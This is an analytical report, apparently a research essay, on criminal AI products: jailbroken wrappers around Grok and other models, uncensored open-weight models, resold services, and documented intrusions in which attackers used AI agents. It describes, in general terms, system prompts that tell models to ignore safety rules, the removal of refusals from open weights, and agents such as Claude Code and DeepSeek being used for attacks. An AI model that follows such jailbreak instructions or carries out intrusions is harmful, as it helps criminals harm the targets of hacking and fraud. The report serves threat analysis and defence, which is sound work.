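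ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* describes the same business model and reports that WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox all relied on legitimate technology companies. Sivesind (2026) writes in *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* that ThreatDown's researchers traced the suppliers through the sites' security settings, domain and certificate records, and the code they send to browsers. The researchers found that most criminal AI products were jailbroken wrappers, resold API access or products that did not exist, and that custom-trained models were rare.

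These findings are less specific than those from the study of Kriminal. The published summaries list the suppliers for all four sites together. Some of these companies, such as Cloudflare, mainly deliver and protect web pages, so a site's use of Cloudflare does not show which model answers the questions.

New products keep appearing. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a commercial attack tool that a Russian-speaking developer built on Claude. Sellers have noticed that some buyers are tired of jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes the service Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

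### How suppliers could shut a wrapper down

A wrapper depends on companies that have rules against this kind of use and staff who handle complaints. Each can withdraw its own part of the service. For Kriminal, the likely effects would be:

| Supplier | What it provides | What Kriminal would lose |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok, the main model | Most chats and agent tasks, until the operators switched models |
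| OpenRouter | Access to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 | Some specialized agents |
| Anthropic (less certain) | Claude, for long documents | The 15-cent chat option |
| Tavily | Web search | Up-to-date information |
| Google Cloud and Cloudflare | Hosting and delivery of the website | The site, until the operators moved it |
| NowPayments | Cryptocurrency checkout | New payments, until the operators found another processor |

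ThreatDown argues that this division makes Kriminal resilient, because no supplier sees the whole operation. Cloudflare can see traffic to a website and NowPayments can see a payment, but neither necessarily knows what the customer is buying. To remove the service completely, someone would have to complain to each company separately and persuade it to act on a small part of the evidence.

The argument is correct about the hosting and payment companies but less convincing about xAI. If Kriminal sends its chats to Grok with the system prompt attached, xAI receives both the customer's request and the instruction to ignore the safety rules. xAI could then see that the account was breaking its rules without knowing about the checkout. The prompt also contains the service's name, so a simple search for it might find the account.

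Keeping the operators out would be harder. They could reword the prompt, leave out the name and open another account, or buy access to Grok through an intermediary. A filter for every suspicious instruction would also catch legitimate customers, such as companies that test their own chatbots against jailbreaks. Trend Micro sells software that checks requests and answers for malicious content, and Sancho and colleagues recommend it for this purpose, so they are not neutral on how well such filtering works.

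Like KawaiiGPT, Kriminal could fall back on other models, since its operators already have access to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The replacement might be worse, and the operators would have to check that their jailbreak worked on it.

A supplier can cut off a wrapper quickly but has to keep watching for its return. Complaints to several companies at once would probably work better, since the operators would have to replace the model, the website and the checkout at the same time.

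Of the companies in these cases, only Google has publicly described taking action. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had updated its policy for Grok on August 14, five days before ThreatDown's findings appeared. Kriminal clearly breaks this policy, which bans jailbreaking and the resale of Grok's answers. Anthropic had acknowledged in January that no AI system on the market had perfect defenses against jailbreaks. When SiliconANGLE published its article on August 19, neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal.

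## Open-weight models without safeguards, downloaded free or resold

Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model once people have copied its parameters, whereas the company behind Grok or Gemini can close the account that a wrapper depends on. Thousands of altered, uncensored versions that seldom refuse requests are free to download. To justify charging for one, some sellers provide an easy-to-use website or a computer powerful enough to run it, while others only describe it falsely.

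### Why people publish uncensored models

A developer can train refusals out of an open-weight model with further examples, or edit them out of its parameters. Many people who do this have lawful reasons. Researchers remove refusals to study how safeguards work and how easily they fail, and security testers want a model that will write attack code for systems they have permission to test.

WhiteRabbitNeo is an uncensored model that its makers advertise to corporate security teams. Cisco Talos describes it as popular among cybercriminals and found that it readily writes phishing emails. Uncensored models are also easy to find. Ollama, a common program for running models at home, offers several, including one based on Meta's Llama 2.

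Little is known about how people use these models, because a model on a private computer sends nothing back to its developer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gathers some anecdotes. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research a bombing. When a user on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, someone recommended a way to remove a model's refusals. These anecdotes are too few to show which uses are common.

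### What the download figures count

In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of guardrails. People and programs had downloaded them more than 22 million times in the 30 days to July 4. Sivesind reports that publication of new models roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

ThreatDown's researchers searched the names of all public models for five terms, including "uncensored" and "unfiltered". They left out broader terms that would have caught general-purpose and adult-content models. They found 15,865 uploads and merged the duplicates, since people often upload the same model again in another file format. They did not test how the models behave, so the count may include some that still refuse harmful requests and miss others whose names don't include the terms.

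Two earlier studies reached different totals:

- Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models in August 2025. They started from 1,218 known examples and used the links between models and training datasets to find more. They then checked a random sample of 84, all of which were uncensored.
- *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and also found a growing population of models with weakened safeguards.

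Lin and colleagues used a much broader definition, so the lower figure for 2026 does not mean that uncensored models have become rarer. Their definition included Mistral-7B-v0.1, a basic text-predicting model that Mistral released without safeguards. That model alone had more than 19 million downloads, many of them presumably by ordinary programmers who wanted a free model to build on.

ThreatDown's count of 22 million downloads is good evidence that uncensored models are plentiful, but it does not measure how many people use them or how many of those people are criminals. The total averages about 3,300 downloads per model, and one hobbyist may try a dozen models in a weekend. A company that installs one model on many servers can also add many downloads. Security Buzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that the figures do not show whether anyone still uses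 the models, or for what. The count can also understate criminal use, because a criminal who downloads a model once can use it for years and share copies privately.

ThreatDown also warns that local models give defenders far fewer chances to detect misuse. This is true of conversations with the model, which no AI company can see. But a phishing email still has to pass through the victim's mail system, and ransomware has to run on the victim's computer, where security software may catch it. ThreatDown sells that kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to stress how little the AI companies can see.

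### Why anyone pays

ThreatDown asks why a criminal would choose a free model over a paid service such as GhostGPT, which costs about $50 a week and sends every request through a provider that can record it or cut off access. With a downloaded model, the criminal pays no fee and no provider sees the requests.

ReliaQuest, a security company that follows criminal forums, sees a lasting shift toward open-weight models. It reports that many users accept weaker results from models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral in return for privacy and predictable behavior. Jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate because those models give better answers.

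But downloading a model is easier than running it well. ThreatDown says using these models takes no specialized expertise, which is fair for a small model on a good home computer. Larger models need more computing power, so someone with an old laptop may reasonably pay for access to a better machine. Other customers may not know that free models exist, or may believe the seller has something better.

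### The leaked service built on Mistral

Customers of one such service paid for a free model and some features that did not exist, according to a December 2026 study by Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University's AI Talent Hub. The company's analysts examined the service's leaked source code. *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* ("Hackers fell for a scam too"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they found.

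The service ran on an open-weight model from Mistral, with instructions in the system prompt to pose as an AI without restrictions. The model based its answers on publicly available cybersecurity articles. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) adds that the product essentially just retold public material.

The sellers had also advertised automatic port scanning and the generation of polymorphic viruses, but the analysts concluded that both features were fictional. Attackers looking for a way into a computer use port scanning to check which of its services accept connections from the network. A language model cannot do this without a separate program that contacts the target, so someone who reads the service's code can see whether that program exists.

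Leaked code is better evidence than a chatbot's description of itself, but a leaked copy can be incomplete or out of date, and the sellers might have added features later. The code also cannot show how often the model refused requests. Telling a model to pose as unrestricted does not remove refusals from its parameters, so customers may have received a lot of role-play and some ordinary refusals. The model may have been Mistral-7B, which CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) lists among its subjects. If so, many buyers could have run it at home.

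More than 4,000 people had registered with the leaked service, and about 200 had paid. The study gives a price range of $60 to $700 for offers of this kind, in which sellers pass off general-purpose models as special hacking tools. CNews gives $20 to $50 a month for ordinary subscriptions, so the higher prices may include longer or permanent access. If each customer paid once, at a price within the study's range, the service took in roughly $12,000 to $140,000.

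Positive Technologies sells security products and could gain from making criminal AI sound powerful. The company says in SecurityLab's *ИИ в кибербезе*, a summary for its investors, that it was equally skeptical of claims by dark web sellers and by security vendors. The finding about the Mistral service makes the threat look smaller, so the company's commercial interest is little reason to doubt that finding.

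### A rough estimate for WormGPT 4

The leaked figures can also give a rough idea of what WormGPT 4 might have earned. About 200 paying customers among a little over 4,000 registered users is a share of roughly 5 percent. Unit 42 found 571 subscribers on WormGPT 4's Telegram channel, and permanent access cost $220. If 5 percent of the subscribers bought permanent access:

- 571 × 0.05 ≈ 29 buyers
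- 29 × $220 ≈ $6,400

This is only an illustration. It applies the share of users who paid for one service to another with different advertising, prices and customers. It also treats followers of a Telegram channel as registered users. The price is also a guess. If all 29 had bought a single month for $50, the sellers would have received $1,450.

The 5 percent share is at least plausible. The original WormGPT's channel reportedly gained more than 5,000 subscribers, while its developer claimed about 200 customers, which gives 4 percent. But the result depends heavily on which group the share is applied to. The user database leaked in February 2026 reportedly had more than 19,000 records. If it belonged to WormGPT 4, the same method gives 950 buyers and $209,000, over 30 times as much.

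### MessiahGPT

MessiahGPT's sellers claim to have trained their own model from scratch, which hardly any criminal seller is known to have done. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), an August survey of underground AI products, describes MessiahGPT's advertisement on BreachForums, its working website and its Telegram community. Visitors get 50 free queries without registering. Paid plans start at $8 a month, and the sellers accept only cryptocurrency and do not check customers' identities.

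The advertised uses include ransomware, password-stealing programs, phishing kits, fraud guides and ways to exploit stolen data. The sellers also promise help with planning physical attacks and making chemicals and explosives, which few of the other tools' sellers mention. A table in the advertisement compares MessiahGPT with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large and presents it as the only one that answers in every category. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were old models by August 2026, and the table compares willingness to answer, which is little evidence of the answers' quality.

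According to the sellers, the model learned from unrestricted manuals, dark web archives, leaked documents and unfiltered web pages. They say it never went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model's behavior. They also say it has 128 experts, or sub-networks, and uses 16 of them for each piece of text.

Trellix acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify these technical claims, but it states as fact that MessiahGPT is not a jailbroken commercial model and calls it "purpose-built criminal AI" in a heading. The only support it gives for this is the advertisement. Trellix reproduces the sellers' demonstration but does not report trying any requests of its own, although the free queries would have allowed a small test.

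The claim is doubtful because even 1,000 customers on the cheapest plan would bring in only $8,000 a month. The sellers' boast about training is also odd. Human feedback teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so a model trained without it tends to be less useful. The number of experts is not proof either, because a seller can invent any number, and well-known open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b have versions with 128 experts, though they use fewer than 16 at a time.

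### APEX AI, offered as software

A seller on DarkForums, another criminal forum, advertised APEX AI, a tool that buyers would run on their own machines. According to Trellix, the seller described it as uncensored and claimed that it takes a target's web domain and returns a complete attack plan, with the commands for each step up to deploying ransomware. The tool supposedly draws on search services that list exposed computers and leaked passwords. If buyers really get their own copies, no AI company can monitor what they ask, and the tool will keep working if the seller disappears.

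The seller published a sample plan that named specific weaknesses at a target, but Trellix could not determine whether the tool produces such results consistently. Interested buyers replied within a day, which is evidence of demand.

A possibly related seller on the Exploit forum charged $100 a month for a service with nearly the same name and made much more modest claims. In the advertisement, the seller described it as ordinary AI with "no magic" and warned that serious work still takes skill. The seller also shared a program that exploits a flaw in WinRAR, a common tool for compressing files, and said the AI had written it. The flaw had been public since the summer of 2025, so the AI could have worked from published descriptions. The seller withheld the source code, which makes it hard to judge how much the AI contributed.

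### Luciferus

Sophos researchers found an advertisement for Luciferus on the Exploit forum on August 24, 2026. The account that posted it had joined in April and posted 21 times, according to Markovic. The seller promises a system that answers without moral or ethical restrictions and claims it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters.

The forum and the service's own website give different names and prices:

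| Level | Forum name and monthly price | Website name and price |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Inquisitor, $35 | Junior, $22 |
| Middle | Archdevil, $55 | Middle, $34.75 |
| Highest | Prince of Darkness, $75 | Pro, $47.14 |
| Custom | Individual Embodiment, price on request | Not offered |

Sophos noted the difference but did not explain it. If the website and forum levels correspond, each costs about 37 percent less on the website. This looks more like a general discount or a currency conversion than a different set of products. For the custom level, the seller promises a private model trained on the buyer's own data, with dedicated computing power.

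In a single test, Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus to write a simple remote access trojan in Python. Such a program lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The chatbot explained in Russian how the program would communicate and carry out commands, then supplied the code, which the researchers did not run. The test supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers direct requests for malware, but it does not show how good the code is.

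The researchers could not confirm the size or origin of the model. They suspect, with low confidence, that it is built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They also warn that sellers who claim a proprietary model have often fine-tuned an open one or just written a system prompt. Sophos considers Luciferus a more stable product than a jailbreak because it appears to use a local uncensored model. But Sophos did not establish where the model runs, and other companies also rent out access to Qwen models. If the seller rents from one of them, Luciferus could lose access to its model, as a wrapper can.

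In January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that they had seen no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Luciferus and the leaked Mistral service fit that observation because, even if their sellers run the machines, Alibaba and Mistral most likely did the expensive training.

### How capable open-weight models are

The value of a resold model depends mostly on how good free models have become. In January, Ciancaglini and Sancho ranked downloadable uncensored models below the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. They published no test results for this ranking, but it was consistent with forum users' complaints about offline models.

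Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models match the results of closed systems on hacking and other security tasks after five to 13 months. This is consistent with the January judgment, because a model can be weaker than today's closed models and still equal last year's. By this estimate, the best open-weight models of December 2026 perform about as well as the best closed models did at some point between November 2025 and July 2026. The January comparison falls within that period, so it may no longer hold for the strongest open models.

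The estimate is uncertain, partly because the usual tests have become too easy. The best models solve 93 to 100 percent of the tasks in Cybench, which come from professional hacking competitions, and 91 to 97 percent of those in CyberGym, which involve reproducing real software flaws. Scores this close to the maximum can hide remaining differences between the leading models. Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026) reports that the researchers want harder tests that also account for differences in testing conditions.

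A harder test by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation still found a wide gap between open-weight models and the leading US models. The agencies had models attack a simulated company network, with many steps from the first break-in to the theft of data. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open-weight model for such tasks as of June 2026, averaged 11. The later steps take longer and require more specialized knowledge, so the averages understate how far Kimi K3 trails the leaders.

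Kimi K3's result is still serious. The agencies concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That is much more than Unit 42 got from WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT in 2025, when the published outputs were single scripts and messages. However, a criminal using Kimi K3 would still have to obtain a stolen password or find another way into the network.

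According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. A criminal would therefore have little need for an uncensored version, at least for these tasks. The count of models with "uncensored" in their names does not capture this risk.

Few criminals could run Kimi K3 on their own equipment, though. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, and running it requires a group of expensive server chips. The uncensored models that people download to a laptop are far smaller and weaker. A seller could rent servers and give many customers access to a large model they couldn't run themselves, which would make resale more valuable than it was for the Mistral service. The servers' owner could shut the seller down,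 but the seller could then move the same model elsewhere.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws, and gave access only to selected defenders. In July ThreatDown predicted that models of similar ability would reach criminal marketplaces within about six months, or by around January 2027. That is nine months after Anthropic's announcement and well within the range that Positive Technologies gives for open-weight models, so the timing is plausible. However, an open model that matches Mythos on a test might still do worse against a network that people are actively defending.

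### Removing hacking material from the training data

Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent. Moonshot announced the new model in October 2026, amid growing fears that more autonomous AI would speed up hacking (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), and promised to publish its parameters by November 4.

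Filtering had a modest effect. It doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The filtered model still scored almost two and a half times as high as its predecessor, so the general improvement in the model far outweighed the filtering.

Part of the difficulty is that hacking depends on ordinary programming skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes major advances in coding, and a model that is better at finding and fixing software bugs is also likely to be better at exploiting them. The filtering may also have come late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model shares Kimi K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later stage, the model would retain whatever the base had learned about attacks.

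Filtering does have one advantage over refusals in a model that anyone can alter, because missing knowledge has to be supplied, while removing a refusal only releases an ability the model already has. Supplying that knowledge takes suitable data, computing time and some expertise, especially for a model of this size, so filtering would probably deter a casual user more than an organized group.

The missing material can also come from outside the model. The leaked Mistral service drew on public security articles, and a user could likewise include a description of a known flaw in a request to a filtered model. This would help less with flaws that nobody has described. Filtering would also weaken the help that defenders get from the same models when testing their own systems.

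## Whether these tools appear in real attacks

A model's score on a hacking test shows what an attacker could do with it, not what attackers have done. Unit 42 made a claim about actual attackers when it concluded in November 2025 that they "are actively using malicious LLMs". Testing that conclusion takes three kinds of evidence:

- **Sale.** Advertisements, price lists and working websites show that someone offers a tool.
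- **Use.** Payment records, chat logs or files from an attacker's computer show that criminals put the tool to work.
- **Harm.** An investigation that links the tool's output to a break-in or a fraud shows that it hurt someone.

The article gives plenty of evidence that such tools are sold. Its evidence that people use them is a count of Telegram subscribers and KawaiiGPT's own user figures, and it has no evidence that they have caused harm. Its conclusion could still be true, so the next step is to check which model each attacker used in attacks that investigators have documented.

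| Attack | Model | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations | Claude | Anthropic, which runs Claude, detected the misuse |
| Attempts on more than 460 targets | Mainly DeepSeek | The attacker's server exposed its logs |
| Intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador | Several, including Claude and GPT-4.1 | Other security companies had reported it |
| Intrusions at Brazilian financial companies | Not identified | Unit 42 inferred the use of AI from file names |
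| A company network breached in under ten hours | Unnamed "frontier" models | The attacker said so, and Unit 42 found traces of AI agents |

### The espionage campaign that misused Claude

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on November 13, twelve days before Unit 42 published its article. According to the training company AI CERTs, the operation had links to China and targeted roughly 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and use the results to select its next step.

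The identification of the model is unusually reliable because Anthropic runs Claude and can examine the requests it receives. The campaign is good evidence that attackers use AI in real intrusions, but not that they use malicious LLMs, because these attackers misused an ordinary commercial product.

The campaign was also unusual at the time. In April 2026, Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models* reported that AI-assisted incidents made up "a very small percentage" of the activity the team tracked. It named only two notable exceptions to the general lack of large AI-driven campaigns: this one and a series of attacks on network devices that Amazon had reported.

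### The exposed operation against more than 460 targets

In July 2026 Unit 42 described an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who had set up DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable systems by itself. The attacker sent orders over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that let the model run commands and search the internet. While carrying out one of these orders, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the attacker's whole workspace and let Unit 42 read the logs.

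In one session from May 2026, DeepSeek chose a recently published flaw in a program for building AI applications and found 84 installations, one of them running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because that installation did not have the settings the attack required. DeepSeek then compared ten families of products and chose a popular tool for automating office work, which had about 25,000 installations in China. It probed roughly 40 addresses and found three vulnerable versions, but this second attack needed an upload form that worked without a login, and the forms it found required one.

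The attacker was more successful when working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that in the manual attacks, the attacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems, about 3 percent of the targets. There may have been more victims, because the attacker had deleted one list of targets before Unit 42 saw the server.

Unit 42 concludes that the autonomous attacks failed by a narrow margin, which is fair, since a less careful configuration would have let at least one of them go further. Its claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes" is hard to accept. Much of the work was searching a database of internet-connected systems and checking the versions of about 40 of them, which an ordinary script can also do quickly.

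DeepSeek is a mainstream model, and the attacker used it through DeepSeek's own API. Hermes Agent came with an optional jailbreak, but Unit 42 does not describe the attacker using it. The attacker did not buy a criminal wrapper but had assembled much of what one provides.

The attacker also tried Western products, but used Claude Code only for connection tests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker toward a more permissive model.

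### The attacks on Latin American organizations

In September 2026 Unit 42 reported two campaigns in Latin America that it said relied on commercial LLMs. One affected a transportation organization, government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The other targeted Brazilian financial companies.

The evidence is better for the first campaign. Two other security companies, Gambit and CloudSEK, had already reported that the attackers used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to solve problems during the break-ins. Unit 42 found that a server used in the campaign hosted NextChat, an open-source chat page that can connect to many models. Unit 42 also saw the attackers fail repeatedly to copy password data from a Windows network and then run a series of numbered scripts, each apparently correcting the last.

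Unit 42 says the server exposed the attackers' prompt history, but its article quotes none of it. The article also states as fact that AI supplied the method that finally worked, though it earlier presented this as an assessment based on the failures and the presence of NextChat.

Unit 42's evidence of AI use in the Brazilian campaign is mostly file names. The attackers tried nine versions of one tool within two hours, and their server held attack programs with words such as "creative" and "careful" in their names. The adjectives look as if someone asked a chatbot for variations. The version numbers are weaker evidence, because human programmers also number their failed attempts.

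Trend Micro has firmer evidence for a campaign that began in late 2025 against Latin American governments and companies in finance, aviation and retail. A badly configured server exposed the attacker's conversations with an AI agent, so researchers could read the attacker's requests instead of inferring them from file names.

### The network breached in under ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion case that Unit 42 investigated for an unnamed company. The attacker got in through a publicly accessible web service and used AI agents to map the network, search the company's code for passwords and take over administrators' accounts. The intrusion took less than ten hours and used more than 50 known techniques. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks.

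During the ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and agent software built for attacks. The claim is probably broadly true, because the investigators found traces of several agents working in parallel and files used to pass information between them. Still, the attacker had a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened victim is more likely to pay. The article does not name the models.

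The attacker also stole keys to the victim's cloud AI services and used them to continue the attack. The victim therefore paid for some of the computing, and the attacker's requests could blend in with the victim's normal AI traffic.

Unit 42's diagram of the attack shows a person setting the goals and making the important decisions, although Unit 42 writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously". An analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) more accurately calls the breach "a human-directed intrusion" in which AI carried out delegated tasks.

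This is the clearest case of serious harm among Unit 42's 2026 investigations. It shows what a capable attacker can do with agents, but it isn't evidence that a beginner could have done the same with a $50 subscription to WormGPT 4.

### Campaigns reported in the fall of 2026

Unit 42's later reports describe more successful attacks. On October 21, *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described a criminal who got around AI safety controls and used AI to help steal passwords, plan telephone fraud and copy databases.

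The following month, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reported a campaign that used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access or stole data at 10 of at least 19 organizations. By contrast, the autonomous attacks in the operation exposed in July compromised nobody.

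*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 24, 2026) describes attackers who used agents to automate intrusions with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the study covered more than ten campaigns between July and September. In each, the attackers broke into a vulnerable web application by conventional means and then handed control to an agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity.

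Cairn and Hermes Agent are open-source frameworks that direct a model's work, much as a wrapper does, but neither is a malicious LLM like WormGPT 4. The user chooses which model to run.

In a case from May 2026, Google concluded that criminals had probably used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool and to write an attack that got past its two-factor login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* reports that the vendor closed the flaw before the criminals could exploit it. The model remains unknown. Google ruled out its own Gemini and Anthropic's Mythos, which leaves many candidates, including an uncensored model, without favoring any of them.

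### Faster intrusions in Unit 42's case data

KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) summarizes Unit 42's work for companies that suffered attacks, covering more than 750 major cases in over 50 countries. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks presents the change as a sign that AI is speeding up attacks.

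WormGPT 4 can have played almost no part in these cases, which date from October 2024 to September 2025, because its sales campaign began around September 27, 2025. KawaiiGPT first appeared in July 2025, so it was available for at most the last three months of that period. Other products came on the market during the period, including Xanthorox and the Grok and Mixtral versions of WormGPT, but the announcement does not link any of them to a case.

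The announcement also does not report how many of the 750 cases involved AI, or whether those cases moved faster than the others. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much AI affected the speed of attacks. Two other factors in the same data may also have made attacks faster. Stolen passwords, weak login settings and similar identity problems accounted for 65 percent of initial break-ins, and an attacker who logs in as an employee can reach valuable files quickly. Encryption appeared in 78 percent of extortion cases, down from more than 90 percent in earlier years, and attackers who plan only to steal data have less reason to spend time preparing to lock a whole network.

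The data cover only organizations that called in Unit 42, so the mix of victims may also have changed. AI probably helped some of these attackers, but that help could have come from mainstream models.

### How Unit 42's assessment changed

In mid-2026, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in *AI, Automation and Attacks* that his team had not seen a meaningful shift in what attackers could do. He said attackers were applying AI to methods they already used, and that media coverage made AI-assisted attacks seem more common than they were. His colleague Richard Emerson agreed that AI had not created fundamentally new ways to break in, but put more emphasis on its growing sophistication. He described one case in which an AI agent handled an extortion operation from beginning to end, though not fully by itself.

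Piazza still held this view after the July investigation. He said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most AI attacks the team saw were "not very successful" and that attackers were still working out how to use the technology.

The team's leaders sounded much more alarmed in late August. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* quotes Sam Rubin, the senior vice president who runs Unit 42, calling the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity". Rubin cited tests of the most capable models and an attack that took less than ten hours, evidently the one that Cruz and colleagues described a week later. CyberScoop reports that this attacker exploited 50 applications, but it probably confused applications with the 50 techniques in Unit 42's account.

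The two assessments differ mainly in emphasis. Piazza described methods, which had not changed much, while Rubin was more concerned with speed and what would come next. But Piazza's remark about unsuccessful attacks seems outdated after the investigations published in the fall. Palo Alto Networks sells a service called Frontier AI Defense, so it benefits from the more alarming assessment.

Neither version supports the November 2025 conclusion. Unit 42 became more worried because of agents and highly capable models, not because it had found WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT in an attack.

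### Why criminals may prefer mainstream models

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that commercial models remained the productive choice even for people with openly criminal aims. Many forum users wanted a private, unrestricted model, but they estimated it would cost from $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that local models made too many mistakes. A seller of attack tools called running a local model "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point also says earlier "dark LLM" services had largely failed to deliver what they promised.

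Check Point's best example of AI-written malware is VoidLink, a framework for controlling compromised Linux machines. One developer built it with a commercial programming tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The developer wrote detailed specifications, and the tool's AI agent produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Check Point's researchers first thought a team had written it. The case is evidence of what a skilled programmer can do with a mainstream product, although Check Point reports no victims.

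These findings agree with those of Trend Micro's Ciancaglini and Sancho, who reported in January 2026 that they had seen no homegrown models running on criminals' own machines.

#### Stolen AI accounts

Criminals can buy stolen accounts and API keys for mainstream models, a trade that Rapid7 considers an underappreciated part of criminal AI. A stolen account lets the buyer work under someone else's identity. It may also contain the owner's conversations and files, such as source code, contracts or customer data, which the buyer can use for extortion.

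The security company Halcyon studied 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets, and found that jailbroken and stolen AI services made up most of what was on offer (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Stolen ChatGPT accounts started at ten cents. A month of WormGPT 4 costs as much as 500 accounts at that price.

Stolen accounts are somewhat less attractive than the comparison suggests. A ten-cent account may be on a free plan, its owner can change the password, and the model behind it still has its safeguards. A buyer who wants direct answers to criminal requests may still prefer a wrapper. But much of what criminals need, such as translating a message or repairing a script, appears harmless, so the safeguards often do not block it.

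Middlemen also sell access to AI models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two such sellers, one of whom offered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Both were new to the forums, but other members quickly endorsed them. Richard Emerson of Unit 42 warns that criminals with stolen access to cloud AI services could run up millions of dollars in charges for a victim, and says some now use that access to train their own malicious models. If so, stolen accounts could eventually help produce the custom criminal models that researchers have rarely found so far.

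### Why use by beginners may leave no trace

The documented cases may give a misleading picture of who uses AI, because they are mostly large intrusions. Victims of small frauds, such as a pensioner who loses $800 to a fake bank email, don't hire Unit 42 to investigate, and the police are unlikely to find out which chatbot wrote the message. The text seldom identifies its source. Gemini may have written an email that came from KawaiiGPT, so analyzing the wording could not show which of the two the criminal had used.

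Cheap tools may be most useful to unskilled criminals, who leave the least evidence. Rapid7 considers the tools an entry point for beginners, and Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon expects a surge of low-skilled attackers. In one of Unit 42's cases, an extortionist with little skill relied on AI to sound competent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI "didn't make the attacker smarter" but made the person "look professional enough to be dangerous". The case shows that AI can help an unskilled attacker, though an ordinary chatbot could have given the same help.

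Skilled users can also be hard to detect. Check Point only learned that AI had written VoidLink because its developer accidentally exposed the working files, and it warns that capable criminals leave few traces on forums. Sophos suggests that some may be experimenting quietly instead of posting about it.

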